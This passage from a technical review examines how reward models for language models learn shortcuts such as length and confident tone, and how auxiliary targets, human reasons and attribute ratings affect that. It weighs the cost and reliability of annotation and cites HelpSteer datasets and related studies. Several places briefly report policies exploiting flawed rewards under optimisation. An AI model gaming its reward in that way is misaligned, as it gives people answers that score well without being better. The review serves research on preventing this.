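A network trained only on birds against grey backgrounds scored 95.5% on the grey test, so even the network that relied most on the background had learned the birds' features nearly as well. Its last layer gave too much weight to the background. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only that layer, on a small held-out set in which the background was unrelated to the type of bird, and matched or beat the best existing methods on standard benchmarks. Retraining it on the original training data worked significantly worse.

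These networks had already learned from a large collection of ordinary photographs. In a second experiment, networks trained from scratch saw images with an easy digit in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. When the digit predicted the label perfectly, the networks relied on it entirely and scored 0% on images where the halves disagreed. When the bottom half showed digits or clothing, a simple classifier could still identify the harder picture's class from the network's internal features. The classifier was much less successful with photographs of cars and trucks, unless the training data included some images where the digit didn't match the label.

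An auxiliary target can help most when quality is hard to compute and the shortcut almost never fails. In a reward model, detecting a subtle mathematical error may be such a case. If the representation already distinguishes quality from length, the result depends on the data used to train the preference head. Better features won't correct the head's weights if the preference pairs still favour length.

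#### Extra tasks can make rare counterexamples count for more

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, asked when training on several tasks helps. One task was to decide whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing. In the 364,000 training pairs, questions that share all their words are usually paraphrases. The test set, PAWS, contains pairs that have high word overlap but often aren't paraphrases, because swapping two words can change a question's meaning.

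The team trained BERT, an early pretrained language model, on this task alone and then jointly with datasets about whether one sentence follows from another. All tasks shared a representation but had separate output layers. Joint training raised BERT's accuracy on PAWS from 36.1% to 45.9%, while its accuracy on ordinary Quora pairs barely changed. RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more data, improved from 42.6% to 51.7% on PAWS.

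The auxiliary data could have taught the model that word overlap is unreliable, or helped it learn more from the few exceptions in the Quora data. To find out which, Tu and colleagues removed the exceptions from one dataset at a time and compared the effect with that of removing the same number of random examples.

| Removed before joint training | Accuracy on PAWS |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.9% |
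| 228 random pairs from the Quora data | 44.3% |
| 228 exceptions from the Quora data | 38.2% |
| 727 random examples from an auxiliary dataset | 45.0% |
| 727 exceptions from the same auxiliary dataset | 44.3% |

Most of the benefit depended on 228 pairs, about one in 1,600 of the main task's examples. The extra tasks made those pairs more useful but were a poor substitute for them.

Preference data contain many possible counterexamples to the length shortcut, as in the datasets that Singhal and colleagues examined. Counterexamples to rarer shortcuts, such as invented authority, may be much scarcer. The Quora labels also had an advantage over preference labels because they recorded whether two questions meant the same thing. A preference label records an annotator's choice, and when the annotator picks a worse answer because it is longer, that pair reinforces the shortcut.

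On a test of word overlap in sentence inference, joint training raised BERT's accuracy from 62.5% to 68.2% but did not significantly change RoBERTa's, which was 74.1% without it. An extra training target that helped an older base model may therefore add little to a stronger one.

#### An extra task can bring in its own shortcuts

The representation must also hold the features that the auxiliary task needs, and the preference head can use those too. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation*, prove that this problem arises in a simple case where two tasks have yes-or-no labels and each label depends on its own feature. Unless the two labels agree exactly half the time, the best classifier for the first task gives some weight to the second task's feature.

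Relying on this correlation is reasonable as long as it lasts. If two labels agree 80% of the time, then without other information, learning that the second is positive should raise the probability that the first is positive from 50% to 80%. But the prediction becomes misleading if the labels stop agreeing. Hu and colleagues also show that when the labels are unrelated, a classifier with limited data will still give the irrelevant feature some weight by chance.

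The tests used two artificial datasets in which the features that cause the label are known. The spurious score measures how much of a model's sensitivity to its input falls on features that do not cause the label.

| Dataset and training | Test accuracy | Spurious score |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic features, one task | 90.6% | 0.128 |
| Synthetic features, two tasks | 88.2% | 0.246 |
| Paired digits, one task | 87.4% | 0.261 |
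| Paired digits, two tasks | 84.6% | 0.328 |

Joint training slightly raised accuracy on the training data, so the model had enough capacity to fit both tasks. But the model did worse on new data because it relied more on the other task's features. To fix this, the team split the representation into separate modules and discouraged each task from using modules that help in only some of the data. Across five benchmarks, this method improved on ordinary joint training by an average of 5.5%.

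An extra target is probably most likely to teach a reward model a new shortcut when it introduces a feature that the preference head would not otherwise have used. Length is already easy to read from an answer, so training on a verbosity rating may not make the model rely on length much more. A rating for formality or confidence could do more harm if it correlates with preference in the training set but not in the answers a policy later writes.

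#### Human reasons help only under some conditions

Training a model on the reasons for an answer seems better suited to reducing shortcuts than training it on unrelated tasks, because reasons identify what should decide the answer. Chen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, tested the simplest form of this idea, in which people mark the passages that support an answer. One model answered from the whole text and learned to predict the marked passages as an auxiliary task. Another first selected passages and then answered from those alone.

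At test time, the team inserted a distracting sentence that resembled the question but did not change the right answer. The table shows how many points each model lost on a fact-checking dataset (FEVER) and two reading-comprehension datasets (MultiRC and SQuAD).

| Model | FEVER | MultiRC | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything, no human reasons | 12.8 | 7.7 | 28.1 |
| Reads everything, predicts human reasons as well | 14.8 | 7.5 | 29.7 |
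| Answers from its own selection, no human reasons | 5.2 | 1.8 | 20.6 |
| Answers from a selection learned from human reasons | 8.8 | 5.0 | 30.0 |

The auxiliary task alone made almost no difference on MultiRC and slightly increased the losses on the other two datasets. Restricting the answer to the selected text helped much more, but supervising the selection with human reasons undid some or all of that benefit. On MultiRC, supervision made the selection overlap more with the human one, but the model also selected 58.7% of the distracting sentences, up from 35.8% without supervision.

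Chen and colleagues had more success when they also inserted random Wikipedia sentences during training and penalised the models for selecting them. On FEVER, this cut the loss from 14.8 to 13.1 points for the model that reads everything, and from 8.8 to 3.9 for the one that answers from a supervised selection. Marking the distractors gave the models information that the human reasons had lacked. The vision-language method *StarFT* (2025) takes a related approach by adding a text-based training term that discourages spurious decision rules.

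Written explanations produce similarly mixed results. In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) trained models of 140 to 774 million parameters to give an answer followed by a human-written reason. They tested the models on examples where common correlations between words and labels point to the wrong answer. With 1,000 training examples, training on reasons raised one model's accuracy on these tests (BART-large) from 73.8% to 75.9%. With more data, it often made models less robust, although larger models within a family tended to do better.

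To check whether the reasons merely limited overfitting, Ross and colleagues shuffled them so that each was paired with the wrong example. Shuffled reasons lowered BART-large's accuracy on the hard examples by 2.5 points instead of raising it, so the content mattered. On commonsense questions, reasons for the correct option raised hard-example accuracy by 2.2 points, while reasons against the other options lowered it by 3.7. These differences are only a few times their standard errors, but they suggest that not every critique of a rejected answer is useful supervision.

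Other results are more favourable. *Explanation-based finetuning makes models more robust to spurious cues* (Ludan, Meng and colleagues, 2023) states its finding in its title. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) also found that training with provided explanations did best on clean tests when the training data contained strong spurious correlations. This held for three datasets and several dataset sizes.

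A study of reasoning models suggests that the form of the target matters. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation*, Xie, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on reasoning written by a larger one, and added a second, equally weighted task of correcting flawed reasoning. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, average accuracy over five benchmarks rose from 44.3% to 51.8%. Two earlier multi-task methods that also used reasoning averaged 41.2% and 43.2%, below ordinary training on the same kind of reasoning.

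The correction task forces the model to distinguish good reasoning from similar-looking bad reasoning, which may explain the gain. But the task also gives the model more text to learn from, and the benchmarks measure general reasoning rather than reliance on a particular shortcut. The improvement is therefore stronger evidence that the training method works than that this explanation is correct.

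Even when a model learns to give good reasons, its reasons and its answers can change separately. *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024) added trigger words that changed which passages a model selected as its reason without changing its prediction. Making the predictions more robust did not make the reasons significantly more robust.

### An extra target without extra labels

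Some benefits of an auxiliary target require no new annotation. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Generalizable Reward Model (GRM), which keeps the language model's original output layer alongside the new reward head. During reward training, the output layer is still trained to generate text, using the preferred answers already in the dataset.

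GRM is meant to keep early training from distorting useful features from pretraining, which can happen because a new reward head starts with random weights. Trained on 8,000 preference pairs, an ordinary reward model scored 65.1% on HHH-Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Freezing the network and training only the head gave 68.8%, and GRM reached 71.9%.

In the version that worked best overall, the loss is

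(1 − α) × preference loss + α × [−ln σ(β ln π(*y* | *x*))],

where π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the output layer gives to the preferred answer *y* after prompt *x*. The default settings are α = 0.01 and β = 0.1. For an answer with ln π = −100, the text term is almost exactly 10 and contributes 0.1 to the total. The preference loss for an undecided pair is 0.69, so the text term has a modest but noticeable effect.

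When ln π is this far below zero, the text term is nearly equal to −β ln π, so GRM is close to adding the ordinary text-prediction loss with weight αβ = 0.001. Yang and colleagues tried that simpler version and got almost the same results.

The table compares GRM with an ordinary reward model, both built on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The training pairs come from Unified-Feedback, while HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench contain different kinds of prompts and answers.

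| Training pairs | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 66.1% → 69.0% | 65.1% → 71.9% | 67.7% → 69.8% |
| 40,000 | 68.8% → 71.5% | 70.3% → 78.7% | 69.1% → 73.0% |
| 400,000 | 72.1% → 73.2% | 73.4% → 79.8% | 71.2% → 73.4% |

On familiar data, GRM's gain shrinks as the dataset grows, as expected if GRM mainly limits overfitting. But the gain on HHH-Alignment remains large even with 400,000 pairs, which suggests that preserving the pretrained features also helps with unfamiliar answers.

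GRM also did better under optimisation. Yang and colleagues tested this with a gold reward model, 20,000 training pairs and best-of-n sampling with n up to 405. With a 7-billion-parameter proxy, the gold score rose by about 1.5 for GRM and 0.5 for the ordinary model. In reinforcement learning, gold scores began to fall early in training with the ordinary models but kept rising with GRM.

GRM remained ahead when the team flipped 25% of the preference labels at random. Random errors push the model in no consistent direction, so a method that limits overfitting can reduce their influence. But a systematic preference for longer answers pushes the model in the same direction on every pair, and the text loss does nothing to counter it. If the preferred answers tend to be long, the text loss even trains GRM to write long answers.

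Results on RM-Bench suggest that GRMs still rely on the shortcut. Zhang and colleagues report that a published 8-billion-parameter GRM scored 83.5% on the easy split and 48.6% on the hard one, while a 3-billion-parameter version scored 89.9% and 44.0%. The comparison has no matching model trained without the text loss, so we can't tell whether GRM training narrowed the gap between the splits.

When Zhang and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter GRM on one dataset and ran best-of-n on prompts from another, the gold score fell as optimisation increased. They saw no clear reward hacking in the same kind of test with a 7-billion-parameter base model.

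Part of GRM's weakness may come from a conflict between scoring answers and predicting text. In experiments that weighted the text loss at 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, GRM's average accuracy on RewardBench ranged from about 45% to 65%, always below an ordinary reward model's. A model with an extra head for predicting attribute ratings beat the ordinary model at every weight except 10.

The comparison puts GRM at a disadvantage, since Yang and colleagues had already found that a weight of 0.1 was too high. At 0.01, though, the two teams' results differ. Yang and colleagues reported 66.8% for GRM and 64.5% for the ordinary model with 40,000 pairs. Zhang and colleagues list a learning rate half as large, which might explain some of the difference.

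Yang and colleagues' results show how easily a developer could choose a poor weight. With 40,000 pairs and the simpler text loss, raising the weight from 0.001 to 0.005 lowered accuracy on Unified-Feedback only from 70.8% to 69.7%. Accuracy on MT-Bench rose slightly, but on HHH-Alignment it fell from 80.7% to 72.4%, erasing most of the gain over ordinary training. Developers should therefore choose the weight using several kinds of unfamiliar answers, because accuracy on held-out pairs from the training source may barely fall even when accuracy elsewhere drops sharply.

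## Which labels to collect, what they cost and how reliable they are

Training on an extra label helps only if the label adds information that the preference labels lack and annotators apply it consistently enough for a model to learn it. Few labels in the public datasets meet both requirements, because the ratings with the highest annotator agreement nearly duplicate the overall judgment, while those that differ from it are noisy.

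### What developers can collect

A simple preference label takes one decision per pair of answers. Three NVIDIA datasets collect more detailed labels. For *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) had about 200 annotators rate 37,120 answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each answer got ratings from one annotator, who did not compare it with other answers. When a prompt has many answers, this takes less work than comparing every pair. Ten answers, for example, need ten sets of ratings but 45 comparisons.

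*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) kept the five scales but assigned at least three annotators to each answer, and two more when the helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points. Each annotator rated both answers to a prompt one after the other, which makes the two scores easier to compare.

The third dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), returned to collecting preferences. Annotators chose the better answer, rated how much better it was, and justified their choice in one or two sentences. They needed a relevant degree for science questions and work experience in software engineering for code.

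| Dataset | Labels | Size | Annotators | Agreement after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | Five ratings per answer | 37,120 answers | About 200, one per answer | Not measurable with one rating |
| HelpSteer2 | Five ratings per answer | 21,362 answers in 10,681 pairs | About 1,000, three to five per answer | 0.43 to 0.79, depending on the attribute |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Strength of preference and a short reason | 40,476 pairs | Over 6,400, three to five per pair | 0.89 for the preference |

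UltraFeedback used GPT-4 instead of human annotators to rate answers from 17 language models. OpenAI's PRM800K has about 800,000 human labels on individual steps of maths solutions. Labelling every step of two ten-step solutions takes up to 20 judgments, while choosing the better solution takes one.

Published prices are rare. HelpSteer2 describes how its contractor sets pay but gives no figure. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports paying crowdworkers £0.30 to give two answers an overall score each, and £0.60 to check both for a list of errors. The median pay was just over £13 an hour, so a typical annotator spent at most about 83 seconds on the first task and 166 on the second, which is not much time to check the facts in two answers.

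### How closely annotators agree

The agreement figures in the table are quadratic weighted Cohen's κ. This is one minus a ratio: the average squared gap between two annotators' ratings, divided by the average squared gap expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Because the gaps are squared, a four-point gap counts 16 times as much as a one-point gap.

In HelpSteer2, agreement between annotators (κ) on helpfulness was 0.465 at first. It rose to 0.706 after the team clarified its guidelines, removed unreliable annotators and kept only the three closest ratings of each answer. Dropping the roughly 10% of samples with large remaining disagreements raised it to 0.791. The project discarded about half of its annotations in total.

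Better guidelines improve the labels, but discarding outliers raises agreement even if nobody rates more accurately. Suppose five annotators rate the wrong €52 answer for helpfulness. Two check the arithmetic and give it 0 and 1, while the other three don't check and give it 3, 3 and 4. Keeping the three closest ratings produces high agreement on the wrong verdict. If careful annotators are in the minority on the pairs where a shortcut misleads people, this filter removes the labels a developer most needs.

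*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) estimates the reliability of a single HelpSteer2 annotator, meaning the share of the variation in ratings that comes from consistent differences between answers rather than from the annotator. For helpfulness, the estimate is 0.48 using all annotators, 0.62 comparing one annotator with the others, and 0.78 using only the three whose ratings the HelpSteer2 team kept. The table uses the second method for every attribute.

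| Attribute | Single-annotator reliability | Correlation with helpfulness | Correlation between the two answers to a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.62 | 1 | −0.08 |
| Correctness | 0.63 | 0.94 | −0.01 |
| Coherence | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Complexity | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.65 |
| Verbosity | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Averaging several annotators helps, but slowly when each one is unreliable. If one annotator has reliability *r*, the average of *k* annotators has reliability

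*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Using three annotators per answer instead of one raises the reliability of helpfulness ratings from 0.62 to 0.83. With three annotators, coherence ratings reach only 0.51, below the figure for a single annotator's helpfulness rating. Coherence ratings would need 14 annotators per answer to reach 0.83.

The coherence annotators may have agreed poorly because the answers differed little in coherence, rather than because they were careless. Modern language models nearly always write coherently. The average coherence rating was 3.64 out of 4, and the ratings were about half as spread out as those for helpfulness. A rough calculation from the published spreads and κ values suggests that two annotators typically differed by about 0.9 points on either attribute. Answers differ by much more than that in helpfulness, but not in coherence. Coherence ratings might be worth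 paying for when the answers come from a weak model, or from a policy that has begun to ramble under optimisation.

The two answers to a prompt tend to get similar complexity ratings, with a correlation of 0.65, so the rating mostly reflects the question. It contains little information about how the answers differ, which is what a preference depends on.

Annotators rate correctness about as reliably as helpfulness, but the two correlate so highly that correctness labels may add very little.

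### When a rating shares the preference's shortcut

The correlation of 0.94 between helpfulness and correctness is higher than the reliabilities would allow if annotators' errors in the two ratings were unrelated. This suggests that it doesn't only reflect people finding correct answers helpful. With unrelated errors, the correlation couldn't exceed the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, even if helpfulness and correctness were the same thing. The highest reliability estimate, 0.78 for one annotator, implies 0.91 for the average of three. If correctness is equally reliable, the maximum correlation is also 0.91. With the middle estimate, it is 0.83.

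These estimates are approximate, but they suggest annotators carry errors from one rating into the other. Someone who overlooks the mistake in the €52 answer will rate it too highly on both scales, and a reward model trained on both labels learns the same error from each. The contaminated label in the previous section had this defect, which is why it helped so little.

An overall helpfulness rating adds even less information to a preference. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared ratings with preferences for 6,667 HelpSteer2 training pairs with a clear preference. The preferred answer had the higher helpfulness rating in 5,494 pairs, the same rating in 1,052 and a lower one in only 121. The ratings do, however, measure how large the difference between the answers is.

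#### The halo effect

The halo effect occurs when an overall impression influences every specific rating. Hosking and colleagues tested for something like it by showing annotators answers that the same model had written for a different prompt. Such answers should count as irrelevant but are no more likely to contain false statements. Annotators rated these answers lower for relevance, but they also reported more factual errors and more self-contradictions in them, although the instructions told them to judge each criterion separately.

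The team suspects that annotators form a first impression of an answer and then find faults that fit it. It suggests precise instructions, several examples and knowledgeable annotators as partial remedies.

Another remedy is to have different people supply the preference and the ratings. Hosking and colleagues did this in their main analysis, where one group scored overall quality and another looked for ten types of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors and misstatements of the request lowered it much less. The factuality label therefore contained information that the overall score underweighted. In HelpSteer2, where each annotator supplied every rating, correctness and helpfulness were almost interchangeable. The two projects also differed in their tasks, guidelines and training, so separating the annotators may explain only part of the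 difference.

#### Confident wording

Using separate annotators doesn't help with a bias that they all share. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues instructed models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and hid those instructions from the annotators. The researchers then carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves and compared the error rates they found with those the crowdworkers reported.

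The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, especially in assertive answers. Their assessments were closer to the researchers' for cautious answers. The crowdworkers thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than answers written without special instructions, while the researchers found fewer. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong.

A factuality rating of this kind would teach a reward model to treat confidence as evidence of truth. The overall scores have the same defect, since their correlation with perceived assertiveness was 0.68. Part of this correlation may be legitimate, because better answers can also sound more assured, but that can't explain the results of the comparison with the researchers' own checks. The researchers were not blind to their hypothesis, and they describe their labels as a useful estimate, not an unbiased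 standard.

Collecting more ratings from the same kind of annotator reduces random error but not the biases those annotators share. To reduce shared biases, annotators need a way to check answers, such as a reference answer, the result of running the code, or enough time to look facts up. Developers can measure a bias before paying for a full dataset. For example, to test whether a confident tone affects correctness ratings, they can take answers known to be right or wrong, write a confident and a hesitant version of each, and compare the ratings.

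#### Length

The correlation between helpfulness ratings and the number of characters in the answer fell from 0.20 in HelpSteer to 0.08 in HelpSteer2, and the correlation between helpfulness and rated verbosity fell from 0.26 to 0.06. These figures show no sign of the strong length bias that Singhal and colleagues found in reward models, but they pool answers to different prompts, so they could hide a length bias within prompts.

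Length can still affect the attribute scores because of how the attributes are defined. The "correctness" scale in all three datasets also covers completeness, so an accurate but brief answer can lose points for missing details. Under the HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines, annotators should penalise irrelevant padding under coherence and missing information under correctness. They may prefer an answer for its length only when the two answers tie on everything else.

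These rules are sensible for judging answers, but the resulting correctness score mixes accuracy with completeness, which often increases with length. The same guidelines include separate checkboxes for "contains incorrect information" and "key information is missing". For a developer worried about length, the first checkbox would probably be a better auxiliary target than the five-point scale.

### Do reasons make annotators more careful?

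Asking annotators for reasons may improve the preference labels themselves. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier annotation projects to support the claim that people weigh context and trade-offs more carefully when they must justify a choice. If so, collecting reasons is useful even if the developer doesn't train on them.

The evidence for this is indirect. HelpSteer3-Preference asked annotators for reasons and reached high agreement, but it also screened the annotators, had three to five people judge each pair, and discarded outliers. A direct test would have to give the same pairs to two similar groups, ask only one group for reasons, and compare both groups' choices with known answers.

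Hosking and colleagues came closest to this. They had annotators look for errors and then give an overall score, and compared those scores with scores from people who hadn't seen the list of errors. For almost every type of error, the scores from the annotators who had looked for errors correlated more strongly with the errors found.

The list may have made the annotators more careful, or they may have wanted their overall score to match the boxes they had just ticked. In either case, a list of specific checks changes what the overall score measures. Including factual errors in the list directs annotators' attention to them, whereas a free-text request such as "explain your choice" lets annotators write "more detailed" and move on.

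### Labels written by models

Model-written labels are usually cheaper and faster to collect than human ones, which is the main argument for datasets like UltraFeedback. The HelpSteer3-Preference paper objects that such data can only be as good as the model that labels them. It puts GPT-4's accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark at 86.0%, though it also argues that the benchmark is flawed, partly because GPT-4 decided some of its correct answers. The paper adds that GPT-4 favours its own answers and those of models trained to write like it. This bias would introduce a stylistic shortcut into the labels. OpenAI's terms also restrict the use of its models' output to develop competing models.

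Models newer than GPT-4 also differ from human annotators in their ratings. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 rate the helpfulness of answers from HelpSteer ten times each, and averaged the ratings. They compared these averages on pairs of answers to the same prompt that the human annotators had rated differently. Sonnet gave both answers the same average in 36% of these pairs and Haiku in 27%. When the averages differed, each model agreed with the humans about which answer was better about 75% of the time. Some of the disagreements are probably human errors, since each human rating came from one annotator.

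Model-written reasons differ more from human ones. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang and colleagues took human justifications from the HelpSteer3 data and used GPT-5 to split each into separate, concrete points. They asked 19 recent language models to judge the same pairs and list five reasons for each judgment. Another model matched these reasons to the human points one to one, so a single vague reason couldn't count several times. Even the best models recovered only around 40% of the human points.

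One of their examples shows a shortcut at work. A user had asked for advertisements of under 100 characters for a product called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both picked the answer that people preferred, so labels containing only the verdict would have been identical. But o3-mini's reasons included the emoji and a heading that read "Under 100 Characters", and it matched none of the four human points. o3 compared the actual lengths, noticed that the other answer never named the product, and matched three.

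The 40% figure doesn't show that the models were incapable of giving the other 60% of the human points. Some justifications had as many as seven points, and five reasons can match at most five of those, or 71%. Two careful people wouldn't list exactly the same reasons either, so 100% is the wrong standard. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the best models compared, also have successors that may do better. But for now, the result is a reason not to assume that a model that agrees with people's choices can also give their reasons.

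Models are more dependable at organising reasons that people have written. Wang and colleagues checked 93 of GPT-5's lists by hand and found that the lists faithfully reflected the original written reasons. A developer could therefore let annotators write freely and have a model organise their reasons.

### Spending a fixed budget

Suppose a developer has £9,000. Hosking and colleagues paid the first two prices below, and the third is their sum. The last two are assumptions: £0.30 for writing a short reason, and £0.15 for each step of two ten-step solutions.

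| Labels for each pair | Price | Pairs with one annotator per task | Pairs with three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall judgment | £0.30 | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| Error checks and overall judgment by the same person | £0.60 | 15,000 | 5,000 |
| Error checks and overall judgment by different people | £0.90 | 10,000 | 3,333 |
| Overall judgment and a written reason | £0.60 (assumed) | 15,000 | 5,000 |
| Step labels on both solutions | £3.00 (assumed) | 3,000 | 1,000 |

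These are payments to crowdworkers in 2023. Specialists cost more, and a project that discards half of its annotations, as HelpSteer2 did, pays twice as much for each one it keeps.

The best option depends on how annotators behave when quality and the shortcut conflict. If one pair in 20 sets a short correct answer against a long wrong one, and 60% of annotators choose the wrong one, then 1,500 of the 30,000 bare preferences concern such pairs, and 900 of those favour the wrong answer. Doubling the budget would double both the right and the wrong labels, so their ratio would stay the same.

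When each annotator has a 60% chance of choosing the wrong answer, using three per pair makes the labels worse, because a majority vote amplifies whichever way most people lean. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 65% of the time with three annotators (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4) and 68% of the time with five.

Now suppose that an annotator who is asked to look for errors finds the decisive one 70% of the time. The same budget covers 15,000 checked pairs. Of these, 750 are of the difficult kind, and 525 of those get a correct error label. A majority vote helps here, since the majority of three annotators would be right 78% of the time. In this case, it is better to buy fewer pairs with error checks.

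If only 30% of annotators chose the long wrong answer, preference labels alone would work better than error checks. The 30,000 pairs would then include 1,050 correct labels on difficult pairs, twice as many as the error checks provide. The preference labels would be right often enough for the model to learn that length is unreliable.

A pilot can distinguish these cases by measuring the error rates, which matter most and which the developer would otherwise have to guess. Collecting both kinds of label on 200 difficult pairs with known answers would cost £180, or 2% of the budget, and would measure each error rate to within about seven percentage points.

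#### Buying extra labels for some of the pairs

The developer can buy different labels for different pairs. The £9,000 could also buy 20,000 bare preferences and another 3,333 pairs with error checks by separate people. The checks would be most useful on pairs whose answers differ greatly in length or confidence, because a shortcut is most likely to have determined the preference there. The few hundred exceptions in Tu and colleagues' experiments suggest that a small, well-chosen set may help more than its size implies.

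*Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) automates the choice of which labels to collect. Its reward model predicts which of two answers is better on each of ten attributes, and a selection rule picks which pair of answers to label next and on which attribute. The rule that worked best estimates how much a label would reduce uncertainty about the model itself. It takes predictions from several plausible versions of the model and subtracts the average entropy of those predictions from the entropy of their average.

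Suppose one version gives the first answer a 90% chance of being more correct and another gives it 10%. The average, 50%, has an entropy of 1 bit, while each separate prediction has 0.47 bits. The label is worth the difference, 0.53 bits, because it would help show which version is right. If both versions predicted 50%, the label would be worth nothing by this measure, even though the outcome would be just as uncertain. This matters for attributes such as coherence, where much of the uncertainty may come from disagreement between annotators, which more labels can't resolve.

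With this rule, the model learned the attributes faster than with random selection, while its accuracy on the overall preference stayed about the same. The experiment used UltraFeedback answers labelled by GPT-4o, so it shows that a developer can save on attribute labels when the labeller is a model. Human annotators have to read both answers before they can judge any attribute, and each further rating then costs little extra, so most of the saving with people would come from choosing the right pairs to label.

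## Training extra heads on attribute ratings

The simplest way to use attribute ratings is to give the reward model one head per attribute and train each head to predict its rating. The developer must then decide which outputs make up the score. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 models add up the attribute scores with fixed weights. ArmoRM uses a small network to set the weights for each prompt. SMORM trains attribute heads alongside an ordinary preference head, which can then score answers by itself. Of the three, only SMORM can therefore use the ratings purely as an auxiliary training target.

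### Fixed weights: HelpSteer2

To train reward models on the HelpSteer2 ratings, Wang and colleagues replaced the language model's output layer with a linear layer that produces five numbers, one per attribute. Training minimises the squared error

Σₖ (*w*ₖᵀe(x, y) − *r*ₖ)²,

where *r*ₖ is the answer's rating on attribute *k* and *w*ₖ holds the weights of that attribute's head. There is no preference loss. If the wrong €52 answer has a correctness rating of 1 and the model predicts 2.5, the error adds 2.25 to the loss, even if the model ranks the two jacket answers correctly.

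For policy training, the team combined the outputs into one score:

0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence.

These weights best separated good from bad answers on RewardBench, which the team also used to evaluate its reward models. Complexity and verbosity do not count towards the score.

Wang and colleagues argue that predicting verbosity explicitly lets the model separate it from overall quality. The design doesn't guarantee this, because the helpfulness head uses the same representation and can also use length. Suppose its output is quality plus 0.3 per unit of length. With a helpfulness weight of 0.65, this adds 0.65 × 0.3, or about 0.2 points per unit of length, to the final score, ignoring the verbosity head. The ratings protect better against this because helpfulness and verbosity hardly correlate in HelpSteer2.

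The quality of the data seems to matter more than the rating format. The same 70-billion-parameter base model scored 88.8% on RewardBench after training on HelpSteer2 and 66.1% after training on the original HelpSteer. HelpSteer has more rated answers, but weaker models wrote them and only one annotator rated each.

Wang and colleagues also used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to train a policy against the combined score. The average answer stayed at about 1,500 characters, but accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 60.3% to 56.3%. The team suspects accuracy fell because the training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions. There was no matching run against a preference-only reward model, so it's unclear whether the ratings caused either result.

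### Ratings and preferences on the same answers

Most comparisons of ratings with preferences use different answers and annotators for each, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the label type. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *HelpSteer2-Preference* by releasing preferences for the HelpSteer2 answers. Annotators rated both answers in a pair, then chose one as slightly better, better or much better. After filtering, 6,766 training pairs remained.

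The team tried two ways of using the strength of a preference, *m*, which is 1, 2 or 3. With *a* and *b* as the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, the losses are

margin: −ln σ(*a* − *b* − *m*)

scaled: −*m* ln σ(*a* − *b*).

For a "much better" pair with a score gap of 0.8, the gradient widening the gap has magnitude 0.31 under the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, 0.90 under the margin loss and 0.93 under the scaled loss. When the gap reaches 3, the gradient is still 0.50 under the margin loss but only 0.14 under the scaled loss. The margin loss therefore trains the model towards a gap of a particular size, while the scaled loss only gives strong preferences more influence.

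RewardBench averages accuracy over four categories: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. Chat Hard is the most relevant to shortcuts because it includes adversarial pairs in which the worse answer can look attractive. All the models in the table started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

| Training | RewardBench average | Chat Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on five attributes | 92.4 | 85.5 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 | 84.2 |
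| Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 80.3 |
| Bradley–Terry, margin | 91.5 | 78.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, scaled | 92.7 | 83.5 |
| Helpfulness regression, then Bradley–Terry | 92.7 | 82.9 |
| Helpfulness regression, then margin | 93.0 | 83.8 |
| Helpfulness regression, then scaled | 93.7 | 85.7 |

The sampling error is roughly 0.6 points for each average and 1.7 for each Chat Hard score. The best rating model and the best preference model trained from scratch are therefore about equal, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as the loss uses the strength of the preference. Adding the other four attributes to helpfulness made no clear difference, which is unsurprising because correctness ratings nearly duplicate helpfulness ratings.

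Training on ratings first and preferences second looks more promising. It raised Chat Hard accuracy by 2.2 to 5.3 points over preference training from scratch, depending on the loss. But these models had two rounds of training, and only the scaled version scored higher than the helpfulness model it started from. Part of the gain may come from starting with a trained head instead of random weights.

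The same annotators supplied both the ratings and the preferences, and the difference in helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the preference. The ratings therefore probably share many of the preferences' errors. The preferences added finer distinctions, because when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time.

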